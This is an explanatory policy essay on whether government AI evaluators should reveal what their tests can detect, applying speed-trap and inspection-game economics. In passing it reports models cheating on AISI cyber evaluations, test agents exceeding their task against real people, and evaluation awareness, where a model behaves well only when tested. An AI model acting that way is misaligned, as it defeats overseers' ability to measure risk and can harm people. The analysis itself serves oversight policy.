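# Should government AI evaluators disclose what they can test?

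## What government AI evaluators do and what they could disclose

Government evaluators test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. Britain founded the first one in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The European Union has its AI Office. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain.

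Evaluators publish some of their findings about particular models. They must also decide how much to reveal about what their tests can detect. If a government says it tested a model and found nothing alarming, readers learn little unless they know how thorough the test was. But a developer who knows the test in detail may be able to pass it without making the model any safer.

### From access to report

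The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it would test four things: misuse, chiefly help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks; the effect of AI on individuals and society; the ability of AI systems to act on their own, for instance by copying themselves online or deceiving people; and the effectiveness of safeguards. Safeguards are the filters and training that developers add so that a model refuses harmful requests.

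The institute lacked the capacity in 2024 to test every model before release, so it chose models by estimated risk, using rough proxies such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be. The developer then has to grant access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it might have produced. White-box access is complete, so the evaluator can inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it. Developers also decide how much to explain about training data and safeguards, and how long the evaluator gets. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had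 less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testing goes from broad to narrow. Automated question sets give a shallow picture of what a model can do across a field. Where the scores look worrying, specialists then try to get harmful help from the model or bypass its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with existing tools, such as a search engine. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a longer task to carry out with little supervision.

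After testing, the evaluator gives its findings to the developer, which decides whether to release the model. The AI Safety Institute said that it does not designate any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. Findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The public gets a selection of the findings, sometimes through the developer. In documents issued with major models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

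Nearly all of this work depends on developers' consent. AISI is part of the British science ministry and CAISI is part of the US standards agency, and no statute gives either one powers over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take legislation. In the United States, nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which acts under the bloc's AI Act.

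Consent can also lapse for reasons outside the evaluator's control. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Access resumed after 17 days, following a change in US policy (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

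### The layers of technical capacity

An evaluator's technical capacity is what it can find out about a model with the people, money, computing power, access and methods it has. An evaluator can disclose some of these and withhold others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Legal powers and access determine whether a test happens. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the agreements, without giving an explanation. Only outsiders lost access to the terms, since the three companies had signed the agreements.

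Staff, money and computing power limit how much testing an evaluator can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises more than 100 technical staff, up from two dozen researchers in early 2024, along with £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing. CAISI has about $15 million this year and less than a third of AISI's staff. Funding also affects how precise the results are. A model's performance varies from one attempt to the next, so evaluators run each task repeatedly, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs. AISI observes that teams can afford fewer trials as each one becomes more expensive.

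Coverage is the list of risks an evaluator can test for. AISI's website names seven research areas, including cyber misuse, autonomy and human influence. It omits chemical and biological misuse, which was a priority in 2024. Because the website presents the seven areas as examples, readers cannot tell whether AISI has dropped that work or left it off the page.

Methods are the software, procedures and statistics used in testing, but not the test questions themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024, and other governments' evaluators have adopted it. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announced a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect, including how to run untrusted code safely. Methods also include elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A model may fail because the evaluator gave it poor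 instructions, poor tools or too little time, so a low score can reflect weak elicitation as easily as a weak model.

The detection limit is the smallest dangerous ability or fault that an evaluator's tests would reliably find. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from a cyber exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, which are commonly used to measure computing. An evaluator that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure each time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cyber task, in human working time, that the best models could complete with an 80% chance of success. The estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task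 to about 14 hours at 50 million. Limited access to a model can also hide its abilities. Charnock and colleagues note that the guardrails on a released model can obscure what it could do without them.

Test items are the questions, tasks and grading rules. The AI Security Institute has published success rates on "private cyber tasks". In 2024 it reported, without publishing the questions, that the accuracy of leading language models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

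Results for a particular model fall outside these layers. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that two open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber performance of closed models from four to seven months earlier, but this revealed almost nothing about the institute itself. The US government has restricted the publication of results while keeping methods open. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and that the centre still had no permanent leader and no new public reports in November. Earlier in the year, the centre sought public comment on draft guidance for automated tests, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and in November it did the same for uplift studies, in NIST's *Towards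 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Some results do reveal testing capacity, since a score published with its token budget indicates something about the detection limit.

### Who learns what from a disclosure

A public disclosure reaches developers, citizens and their legislators, allied governments, hostile states and also AI models, because developers train models on public text. The same fact can benefit some of these audiences and harm others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made such a disclosure in August 2026, when it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more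 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. For some weeks, then, AISI had a gap in its coverage that it had made public.

A developer with a model ready in September could infer that AISI would not run its most demanding cyber tests on it. That might have led a careful company to do more testing of its own, but it also gave a company in a hurry a chance to release a model without facing those tests. Citizens learned that the evaluator had made a serious mistake and admitted it. Legislators, who already question ministers about AI, gained another issue to raise. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a March 2026 question on British capacity to research AI that might evade human control. The minister replied by describing AISI's work with developers and the vulnerabilities it had found.

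Allied governments could check their own test set-ups for the same fault, and knew that AISI's silence about a new model didn't mean its tests had found no problems. Hostile states learned that a body with access to unreleased models had lacked some basic controls. That is valuable to them because evaluators' access is itself a target. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found no common framework for granting or revoking such access and no standard way of managing credentials, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A later model could also learn what an AISI test looks like from an account of how AISI monitors its tests and restricts their internet access.

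An evaluator can brief a parliamentary committee or an allied government in private. But anything it tells the public is also available to developers and foreign intelligence services, and can end up in the training data for future models.

### The arguments for disclosure and for secrecy

The UK government made both arguments when it founded its institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and also said that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work requires "very sensitive knowledge".

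One argument for disclosure is that it could help deter developers from cutting corners. Deterrence depends on how likely developers think they are to be caught and how serious they expect the consequences to be.

1. A developer gains something by cutting a corner, such as an earlier release, and loses something if an evaluator finds out.
2. The developer compares the gain with the loss multiplied by its own estimate of the chance of discovery.
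3. Credible evidence that the evaluator can find such faults raises that estimate.
4. So a developer that knows what the evaluator can do will cut fewer corners.

Suppose a shortcut would gain a developer a month's head start worth £10 million, and being discovered would cost it £200 million (both figures are invented). The shortcut is then a bad bet if the developer puts the chance of discovery above 5%. Evaluators who work by consent have trouble imposing such a loss, because they can neither block a release nor fine anyone. They have to rely on embarrassment, on customers, or on another part of government acting on their findings, and it is harder to embarrass a developer when the findings are unpublished. Disclosing what evaluators can test can also lower a developer's estimate of the chance of discovery. A developer who had imagined a formidable agency will worry less after reading that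 it has a small budget and a few days of access.

Disclosure also lets outsiders judge a verdict, even if nobody misbehaves. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests, so to weigh a clean result they need to know how often the test would miss a danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and an evaluator whose test never raises false alarms reports finding nothing. If the test catches 90% of such cases, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1%. If it catches 30%, the estimate should fall only to about 7%. The public statement would be the same in both cases. Taylor (2026), who established CAISI, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calling for consistent checks on powerful systems against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable".

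The argument for secrecy has these premises.

1. A developer that knows a test can raise its model's score without reducing the risk.
2. Anyone who knows what an evaluator cannot detect can exploit the gap.
3. Some test materials are dangerous in themselves, because they contain knowledge or techniques that an attacker could use.
4. So an evaluator that publishes its tests and its gaps makes its results less informative, and may do direct harm.

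Gaming a test means changing its result without changing the risk it is meant to measure. The familiar form is teaching to the test. For example, a developer trains a model to refuse the particular requests on a known list, but the model still answers the same requests when they are reworded. AISI keeps the details of its methodology confidential to prevent gaming.

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. It can happen without bad intent, because once an evaluator publishes its questions, a developer can unknowingly include them in the next collection of training text. The model may then answer from memory.

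Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model might refuse a harmful request in a test but comply with it in ordinary use. The more an evaluator publishes about its test environments, the more information later models have for recognising them.

The premise about dangerous materials is the hardest to dispute. An evaluator that measures how well safeguards hold has to collect ways of breaking them. In early work with the company Faculty AI, the AI Safety Institute found that the more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled people. Publishing working examples would give those methods to anyone who read them.

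The premise about gaps is less secure, because developers often know the gaps already. A company that gave an evaluator five days and black-box access knows how limited the test was. Publication can also help close a gap. AISI shared its results on token budgets with foreign partners, who can now correct their own limits.

Withholding the test also doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it keeps at least some of those tasks private. Secrecy can also make it hard for outsiders to tell an evaluator with weak tests from one with strong tests, since both have as much reason to keep their tests confidential.

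## The speed-trap model of secret and announced enforcement

An evaluator that can test for only some of the risks a model poses must decide whether to tell developers which risks it can test. Police forces face a similar choice about whether to announce where their speed traps are. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) modelled that choice and applied the answer to school exams. A revised version appeared in 2006 as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. The AI examples below use Lazear's formulas with invented numbers.

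### Police, miles and fines

A police force has G officers to cover Z miles of road, and each officer can watch one mile. A driver who speeds on a watched mile pays a fine of K. Speeding on one mile is worth V to the driver, in time saved or enjoyment.

If the police keep their positions secret, every mile has the same chance, G/Z, of having an officer on it. A driver who speeds on a mile gains V and expects to lose KG/Z in fines. So drivers obey the limit everywhere if KG/Z is greater than V, and nowhere if it is smaller. If the police announce their positions and the fine, K, is larger than V, drivers obey the limit on the G watched miles and speed on all the others.

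Secrecy is therefore the better policy for a force with enough officers or high enough fines. Announcement is better when KG/Z < V < K, meaning the fine would deter a driver who was sure of being caught, but the average risk is too low to deter anyone. With announcement, drivers at least drive safely on the miles the police watch.

Lazear used this result to dispute the common view that good exams are unpredictable. Primary school teachers tell pupils exactly which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam. Young children find the material hard to learn, and they would learn nothing if they had to study a whole dictionary with only a small chance of being tested on any given word.

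Drivers and pupils also differ from one another, so Lazear let V vary. In one of his examples there are 100 things to learn, ten exam questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, and the effort of learning an item lies between 0 and 1. If most items are near the high end of that range, a pupil learns an average of 0.25 items when the questions are secret and 2.5 when they are announced. If most are near the low end, the averages are 9.75 and 7.5. An enforcer should therefore spread its checks thinly and keep them secret if a small expected penalty changes a lot of behaviour, but concentrate them and announce where they are if people respond only to a large one.

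### Twenty risk areas

Suppose an AI model poses risks in 20 areas. A developer saves 2 by neglecting its safeguards in any one of them, and loses 10 each time an evaluator catches it doing so. The evaluator has the staff to test five areas per model, and the developer knows that number but not which five. Each area has a one in four chance of being tested, so the expected loss from neglecting it is 2.5. This is more than the 2 saved, so the developer secures all 20 areas. If the evaluator had named its five areas in advance, the developer would have secured only those.

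Now suppose the evaluator can test only three areas. The expected loss falls to 1.5, so under secrecy the developer secures nothing. If the evaluator named the three areas, the developer would secure those three.

The weaker evaluator can do better than either by announcing a list of areas longer than its test, as Lazear allows an examiner to do. It could name 14 areas and say that it will test three of them. The expected loss in each area is then 30/14, or about 2.1, so the developer secures all 14. With 15 areas on the list, the developer would exactly break even.

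| Areas the evaluator can test | All locations secret | Exact locations announced | Best shortlist announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 secured | 5 secured | 20 secured (every area on the list) |
| 3 | 0 secured | 3 secured | 14 secured |

The drawback of the shortlist is that it openly leaves six areas untested. These should be the areas where neglect would do the least harm, much as Lazear suggests putting police on congested roads, where accidents do more harm.

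Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, reached a similar result with messages to drivers. In their example, a driver will park illegally unless the chance of a fine is at least one in three, and a city has enough inspectors to make that chance one in four. If the city says nothing, it deters nobody. If it reports truthfully whether an inspector is nearby, it deters drivers a quarter of the time. It does best by sending a "high risk" message whenever an inspector is nearby and also two-thirds of the time when none is. A driver who gets that message faces a risk of exactly one in three and does not park illegally, so the city deters illegal parking three-quarters of the time.

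Drivers know the city's messaging rule, so the city doesn't fool anyone. But the city has to keep to the rule, because drivers would stop believing the "high risk" message if the city sent it all the time. An evaluator with a shortlist has the same problem, because it would be tempted to add a few areas it didn't intend to test.

### Hiding where the police are and hiding how many there are

Lazear assumes that the odds of an audit and the size of the fine are known in advance. His drivers know how many police there are, but not where they are. A driver who didn't know the number would have to use a guess in place of G, and whether secrecy works would depend on that guess.

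In the AI example, the break-even point is four areas. A developer will secure all 20 areas if it thinks the evaluator can test five, and none if it thinks the evaluator can test three. If an evaluator can test five areas but keeps that number secret, and developers believe it can test only three, they will secure none of the 20. The evaluator should therefore publish how many areas it can test, but not which ones.

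The opposite mistake helps a weak evaluator. If it can test three areas and developers believe it can test five, they secure all 20, and they would stop doing so if corrected. Such an evaluator has reason to say little about its staff and budget, though developers may draw conclusions from its silence. *Ambiguity & Enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2020) suggests that police departments could similarly use uncertainty to hide staffing cuts from the public.

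So Lazear's argument for secrecy gives a capable enforcer a reason to hide where it looks, but no reason to hide how much it can do. It even gives the enforcer some reason to advertise that capability.

Guo, An and colleagues studied hiding the number of patrols in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. Police protect three districts with either one or two patrols, and each number is equally likely. A successful attack on district A or B gains the attacker 12 and costs the police 12, while district C is worth only 2. If police with two patrols reveal both and commit to the odds of guarding each district, they lose 1.5 on average. If they hide one patrol, the attacker can't tell how many there are and still attacks A or B. The police have a patrol in each, so they lose nothing.

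The advantage of hiding a patrol depends on the police and the attacker having opposed, or nearly opposed, interests. When Guo and colleagues set the police's gain from stopping an attack on C at 8, the police earned 0.5 by committing and 0 by hiding a patrol. Commitment did better because it steered the attacker towards C, where the police gained from stopping an attack.

This example fits a hostile state better than a developer. In it, the attacker always attacks somewhere, so the police can only influence where. An evaluator wants developers to have nothing to hide, and most developers would rather not release a model that causes a disaster.

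Calford and DeAngelo questioned another part of the argument for secrecy, its assumption about how people respond to unknown odds. Drivers in Lazear's model treat every mile as equally risky, but real drivers might assume the worst or assume they will be lucky. In theory, an enforcer that wants to prevent violations should not tell people who dislike uncertainty how it divides its checks, but should tell people who like uncertainty.

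They tested this in a laboratory, calling the roles supervisor and worker so that attitudes to the police would not affect the results. Workers always knew the total amount of monitoring, and supervisors chose whether to reveal how it was divided between two options. Workers facing a supervisor who wanted to prevent violations tended to take more risks when they didn't know the split. Supervisors revealed the split about 70% of the time. Laboratory subjects playing for small prizes may not behave like the managers of an AI company, but the experiment weakens the assumption that uncertainty makes people careful.

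### Committing to random checks

Economists call the contest between an inspector and someone who might break a rule an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why such a game has no stable outcome in which each side always does the same thing. If the developer always complies, the evaluator would rather save the cost of testing. If the evaluator never tests, the developer stops complying, so the evaluator starts testing again and the cycle repeats. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, so some neglect continues.

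In an example with a single risk area and the same gain of 2 and penalty of 10, a test costs the evaluator 1 and prevents harm worth 5 if the developer has been negligent. The outcome is stable when the evaluator tests 20% of the time and the developer neglects the area 20% of the time, because neither can do better by changing its own rate.

If the evaluator announces that it will test slightly more than 20% of the time, and the developer believes it, the developer no longer gains from neglect and always complies. The evaluator does almost the same amount of testing as before but eliminates the neglect.

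von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended this result, which goes back to the mathematician Michael Maschler, to a series of periods in which the inspector has only a few inspections to use. Suppose there is one inspection for three periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. The inspector uses the inspection in the first period with a probability of one in four. If it is still available, the inspector uses it in the second period with a probability of one in three, and otherwise uses it in the third. When the inspector commits publicly to these odds, the other side obeys for as long as the inspection remains unused. Once it has gone, the violations begin.

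This suggests that an evaluator should avoid letting developers see that it has run out of tests. AISI was in roughly that position for some weeks in 2026, when it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

The inspector's promise is hard to keep because once everyone is complying, each inspection looks like a waste of money. Von Stengel proposes using a randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, whose odds outsiders can verify. An AI evaluator could publish the odds that it will test each area and let an outside auditor watch the draw, so that developers know their risk but not the result.

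### Random crackdowns

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that an enforcer may do better still by announcing that it will treat identical people differently. Suppose that half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being caught, so all 50 potential criminals offend and the crime rate is one half.

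Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes, that eye colour has nothing to do with crime, and that the police announce they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. No brown-eyed citizens offend, but the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes do, so the crime rate falls to one quarter.

Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need more than two groups, however criminal inclinations are distributed. As in Lazear's exams, whether they need two depends on whether people respond to a small risk or only to a large one. The AI shortlist is a crackdown of this kind. It raises the risk in 14 areas just enough to change the developer's behaviour and leaves the other six alone.

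The researchers also looked at real crackdowns on speeding. Between 2000 and 2003, police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced some of their radar checks in advance and moved them around the roads more or less at random. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. The researchers compared speeding in announced and unannounced checks to estimate the deterrent effect of extra enforcement. They concluded that the lives saved by a little more enforcement would be worth roughly what the enforcement cost.

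A crackdown works only if people can't easily move out of the targeted group. Drivers can avoid a crackdown on one road by taking another, but citizens can't avoid one based on eye colour. An AI company can't become a different company, but it could delay a release until a crackdown was over, or move its safety staff from areas that aren't on the list to areas that are.

### The Rajasthan checkpoints

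Experiments can test how quickly people find out where an enforcer looks and what they do about it. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints, run with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The trial covered 223 police stations in the autumns of 2010 and 2011. Before it, the police in these areas had almost never checked drivers for alcohol.

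Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned the stations to three groups. In 75 of them, the police always set up their checkpoint at the top-ranked place. In 72, they moved it among the three places on random days. The other 76 had no campaign and served as a comparison. Checks ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months.

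Over the campaign and the 90 days after it, the stations with rotating checkpoints had 35% fewer night-time accidents and 36% fewer night-time deaths than the comparison stations. The figure for deaths is less certain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Stations with fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant reduction in either. The difference between rotating and fixed stations was significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract lists reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but its main text gives those figures for all the stations with a campaign.

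The number of drunk drivers caught helps to explain the difference. At fixed locations, the police caught fewer per night as the weeks went by, and fewer where they held checks more often, while the number stayed roughly steady at rotating locations. Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were and were avoiding them.

However, they did not all move to the next-best road. After the campaign, the police held one last check on the second-ranked road in every area. Where they had previously checked only the first road, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than in the comparison areas, although this estimate is imprecise. Drivers who had met the police on the first road seem to have suspected that the police were on the second as well. The researchers' model of driver behaviour suggests that the displaced drivers went to the third road, where they expected few police.

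The trial is good evidence for keeping locations unpredictable. It didn't test the effect of announcing them, because the police never told drivers where the fixed checkpoints were. The fixed checkpoints are closer to an evaluator that keeps its coverage secret but tests the same things every time. With air-pollution monitors, polluters can learn the pattern immediately from published schedules.

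The trial also didn't test the disclosure of capacity. The researchers considered an information campaign but couldn't be sure that it would reach all drivers in time, so they simulated one. They gave the simulated police 20 checkpoints per station and looked for the best way to use them. With drivers' actual beliefs, the best enforcement campaign cut drink-driving by 67% if the police gave no warning and by 72% if they announced its start. In another simulation, where drivers already had accurate beliefs about how the police ran their campaigns, drink-driving fell by 97% without any warning.

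The researchers estimated that before the trial, drivers expected a crackdown to last about three days, because earlier traffic campaigns had consisted of one or two checkpoints. Much of the benefit of a longer crackdown was used up in convincing drivers that this one was different. This supports telling people how much an enforcer can do, though the evidence comes from a model fitted to the trial rather than directly from the trial.

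### How well the model fits AI developers

Unlike police, who deal with thousands of strangers, an AI evaluator deals with a few companies and needs their help to do its work. A developer that hosts its own model can often see the evaluator's queries, and it receives the findings afterwards, so it learns which areas the evaluator tested. Secrecy only has to last until the developer has finished its own safety work, so an evaluator could preserve secrecy by testing late, but this would leave little time to fix any problems it finds.

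The companies also come back with new models. According to *Computing equilibria with partial commitment*, attackers are usually assumed to know a defender's odds because they can watch the defender repeatedly before they act. A developer on its fourth model has a similar record of what the evaluator tests. The police in Rajasthan dealt with this by rotating between roads, since they could park on any of them. An evaluator can't switch to biology if it has no biologists and no biology tests. To stay unpredictable, it would need tests ready in many more areas than it uses on any one model. If it has built tests in only five areas, developers will eventually work out which five, and it will secure only those areas.

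One advantage of having few developers is that the evaluator can speak to each of them separately. Lazear found that teachers who care about their subject will cover most of it even under slight pressure, while less motivated teachers need to know what the exam contains. An evaluator could in principle tell a careless company exactly what it will test and withhold this from a careful one.

The penalty, K, is a more serious difficulty. With five areas under test and a gain of 2 from neglect, secrecy works only if the penalty for each failure is above 8. With three areas, it has to be above 13.3. If the penalty is zero, neither secrecy nor announcement deters anything. AISI and CAISI cannot impose formal penalties, so K is only the indirect harm a company suffers from a bad result, which may be large for one company and negligible for another.

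Lazear also assumes a separate fine for each violation. If the largest possible penalty is instead a loss of 10 from a single delayed release, a developer that neglects all 20 areas saves 40 and loses only 10. Secrecy then fails to deter neglect even when the evaluator can test five areas. The evaluator would need penalties that grow with the number of faults it finds.

In the model, a patrol catches every speeding driver on its mile, but AI tests miss some problems. If an evaluator secretly tests five areas and catches neglect only 70% of the time, the developer's expected loss in each area falls from 2.5 to 1.75, and the developer secures nothing. Announcing the five areas would still lead the developer to secure them, because the expected loss in each would be 7. An evaluator whose tests miss more therefore has more reason to say where it will look, even if it covers many areas.

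Lazear also assumed that learning one thing doesn't make another easier, and conceded that this is unrealistic, since algebra helps with calculus. Work on one safeguard may likewise make others easier. Suppose that securing any area requires shared work costing 8, such as building a system to detect harmful requests, and that each area then costs only 1 more. Securing all 20 areas costs 28 instead of 40. If the evaluator can test only three areas and the penalty for each failure is 10, a developer that neglects everything faces an expected loss of 30, which is more than the 28 it would spend on securing every area. Under secrecy, the developer would now secure all 20 areas, where previously it secured none.

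Carry-over is not guaranteed, though. Lazear cites research by Daniel Koretz and colleagues on American pupils who switched from one standardised test to another covering similar material. Their scores fell at first, then recovered as they got used to the new test. When they went back to the old test, they scored lower than before the switch. Much of what they had learned was specific to the test.

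The case for announcement applies to risk areas but not to the questions used to test them. In Lazear's model, a driver who slows down on a watched mile is driving safely there, and a child who learns ten words for a spelling test can spell them. Securing one risk area is likewise worthwhile in itself, but teaching a model to pass a published test question may achieve nothing beyond a correct answer to that question, which is worth very little. Bank regulators have had a related argument over how much of their stress-test models to publish.

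## What a regulator's claims and silence tell the firms it watches

Drivers in Lazear's model know how many officers are on duty, but AI developers often don't know how much an evaluator can test. They have to judge this from what the evaluator publishes, claims and leaves out.

### How silence comes to mean weakness

Suppose evaluators range in capacity from 0 (finds nothing) to 1 (finds everything), with every level equally likely. Each evaluator knows its own level, can prove it without effort or expense, and wants developers to think it is strong.

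If every evaluator stayed silent, developers would assume the average, 0.5. Any evaluator above 0.5, such as one at 0.9, would do better by proving its level. Once those evaluators disclose, the silent ones must lie between 0 and 0.5, so developers lower their estimate of them to 0.25. Evaluators between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by disclosing, and the estimate falls to 0.125. This continues until only the weakest evaluator has nothing to gain from disclosure.

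Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom separately developed the argument for sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of their goods, and who can be vague but cannot lie. Vagueness doesn't help these sellers, because a sceptical buyer assumes the lowest quality consistent with what they say. A developer who reasoned this way would take AISI's "more than 100" technical staff to mean 101.

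In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. A careful buyer would ask why the salesman chose that chart. Firms have similar reason to ask why an evaluator publishes results on cyber attacks but nothing on biology.

In practice, people keep quiet far more often than the argument predicts. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), which covers corporate law, points to firms that hold back information investors would value, defendants who stay silent and politicians who don't release old tax returns. It suggests that silence can be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what the audience wants to hear. Evaluators have several audiences that want to hear different things. A long list of serious flaws might persuade developers that an evaluator is skilled, but annoy a minister who is trying to attract AI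 investment.

The argument also assumes that evaluators choose to be silent. The White House imposed CAISI's silence about its model assessments in June 2026, so developers can infer little from it about the centre's skill. A strong evaluator may also stay silent if it expects developers to discover its strength anyway. Once some strong evaluators are silent, silence looks less like a sign of weakness, so others can stay silent too.

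### When disclosure has a cost

To prove its capacity, an evaluator may have to release details that help developers game its tests. Suppose its payoff equals the capacity others believe it has, minus 0.2 if it discloses. Evaluators with capacity above some cutoff, x, will disclose, and the rest will stay silent.

1. An evaluator exactly at the cutoff gets x − 0.2 if it discloses and x/2 if it stays silent, because x/2 is the average of all the silent evaluators.
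2. It is indifferent when x − 0.2 = x/2, so x = 0.4, and silence implies an average capacity of 0.2.

The cost therefore stops the unravelling. Developers assume a silent evaluator is at 0.2. An evaluator at 0.35 stays silent even though this underestimates it, because disclosing would leave it with only 0.15. An evaluator at 0.05 benefits from being overestimated.

With other costs up to 0.5, the cutoff is always twice the cost, and the average among silent evaluators equals the cost. So silence is a worse sign when disclosure costs less. If publishing a budget costs 0.01, only evaluators below 0.02 will keep it to themselves. If proving an ability to test for biological misuse costs 0.4, because the proof contains dangerous knowledge, even an evaluator at 0.79 will say nothing. AISI's list of research areas omits chemical and biological misuse, which is weak evidence that AISI can't test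 for them, although naming the subject would cost much less than proving competence in it.

How harmful developers think disclosure is for the evaluator also affects deterrence. The developer in the earlier example saved 2 by neglecting a risk area and lost 10 if caught, so it would comply only if it saw at least a 20% chance of being caught. Suppose an evaluator's capacity is its chance of finding a fault. If developers put the harm from disclosure at 0.3, they will also put a silent evaluator's capacity at 0.3, and this developer will comply. If they put both at 0.15, it will not. Weak evaluators therefore have a reason to exaggerate the harm, and outsiders should ask what harm disclosing a particular fact would do before they accept the need for secrecy as an explanation for silence.

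### Claims that developers can check

Unravelling works only if evaluators can prove what they disclose. If an evaluator announces without proof that its tests are thorough, the statement is what economists call cheap talk. Developers have no reason to take notice of it, because if they believed it, every weak evaluator would say the same.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film *Dr. Strangelove* to illustrate the problem. The Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has told nobody. When the Soviet ambassador reveals that the machine exists, an American general dismisses it as a trick. Green and Long expect real governments to react similarly if a rival merely claims that it can disable their missiles or find their submarines.

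A claim without proof can still be believable when the speaker has no motive to mislead. AISI had little to gain by inventing the August 2026 incident in which its test agents attacked real people, so developers could believe the announcement. A regulator's claims that it can test well need stronger evidence, because it could gain by exaggerating.

An evaluator can support its claims with evidence it doesn't control. Legislators can compare a claimed budget with the public accounts, and engineers can run Inspect, AISI's testing software. An evaluator can also point to results that a weak evaluator couldn't have produced. If it shows a developer a way around the developer's own safeguards, the developer can reproduce the result and confirm that the evaluator can find such a flaw. AISI's published findings provide similar evidence to a wider audience. However, a list of discovered flaws shows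 only the evaluator's minimum capacity, because it doesn't show how many other flaws the evaluator missed.

### Partial disclosure of enforcement resources

An enforcer that can make believable statements still has to decide how precise to make them. The parking example from Hernández and Neeman concerned messages about whether an inspector was nearby. Their general model covers a city whose total enforcement resources vary, for instance because inspectors don't show up. Drivers know the possible amounts and their probabilities, but only the city knows the actual amount on a given day.

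In one example, the city has three districts, which need 2, 3 and 4 units of enforcement to deter illegal parking, or 9 in total. Each day it has 1, 10 or 14 units, each equally likely, and divides them among the districts in proportion to their needs. If the city says nothing, drivers expect the average of 8.3 units, which is too few to deter them in any district. If it always reveals how many units it has, it deters them everywhere on two days out of three.

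The city does even better by announcing "high enforcement" whenever it has 10 or 14 units, and also on three-quarters of the days when it has only 1. Drivers who hear the announcement expect exactly 9 units on average, so they park legally. The city deters illegal parking everywhere on 11 days out of 12.

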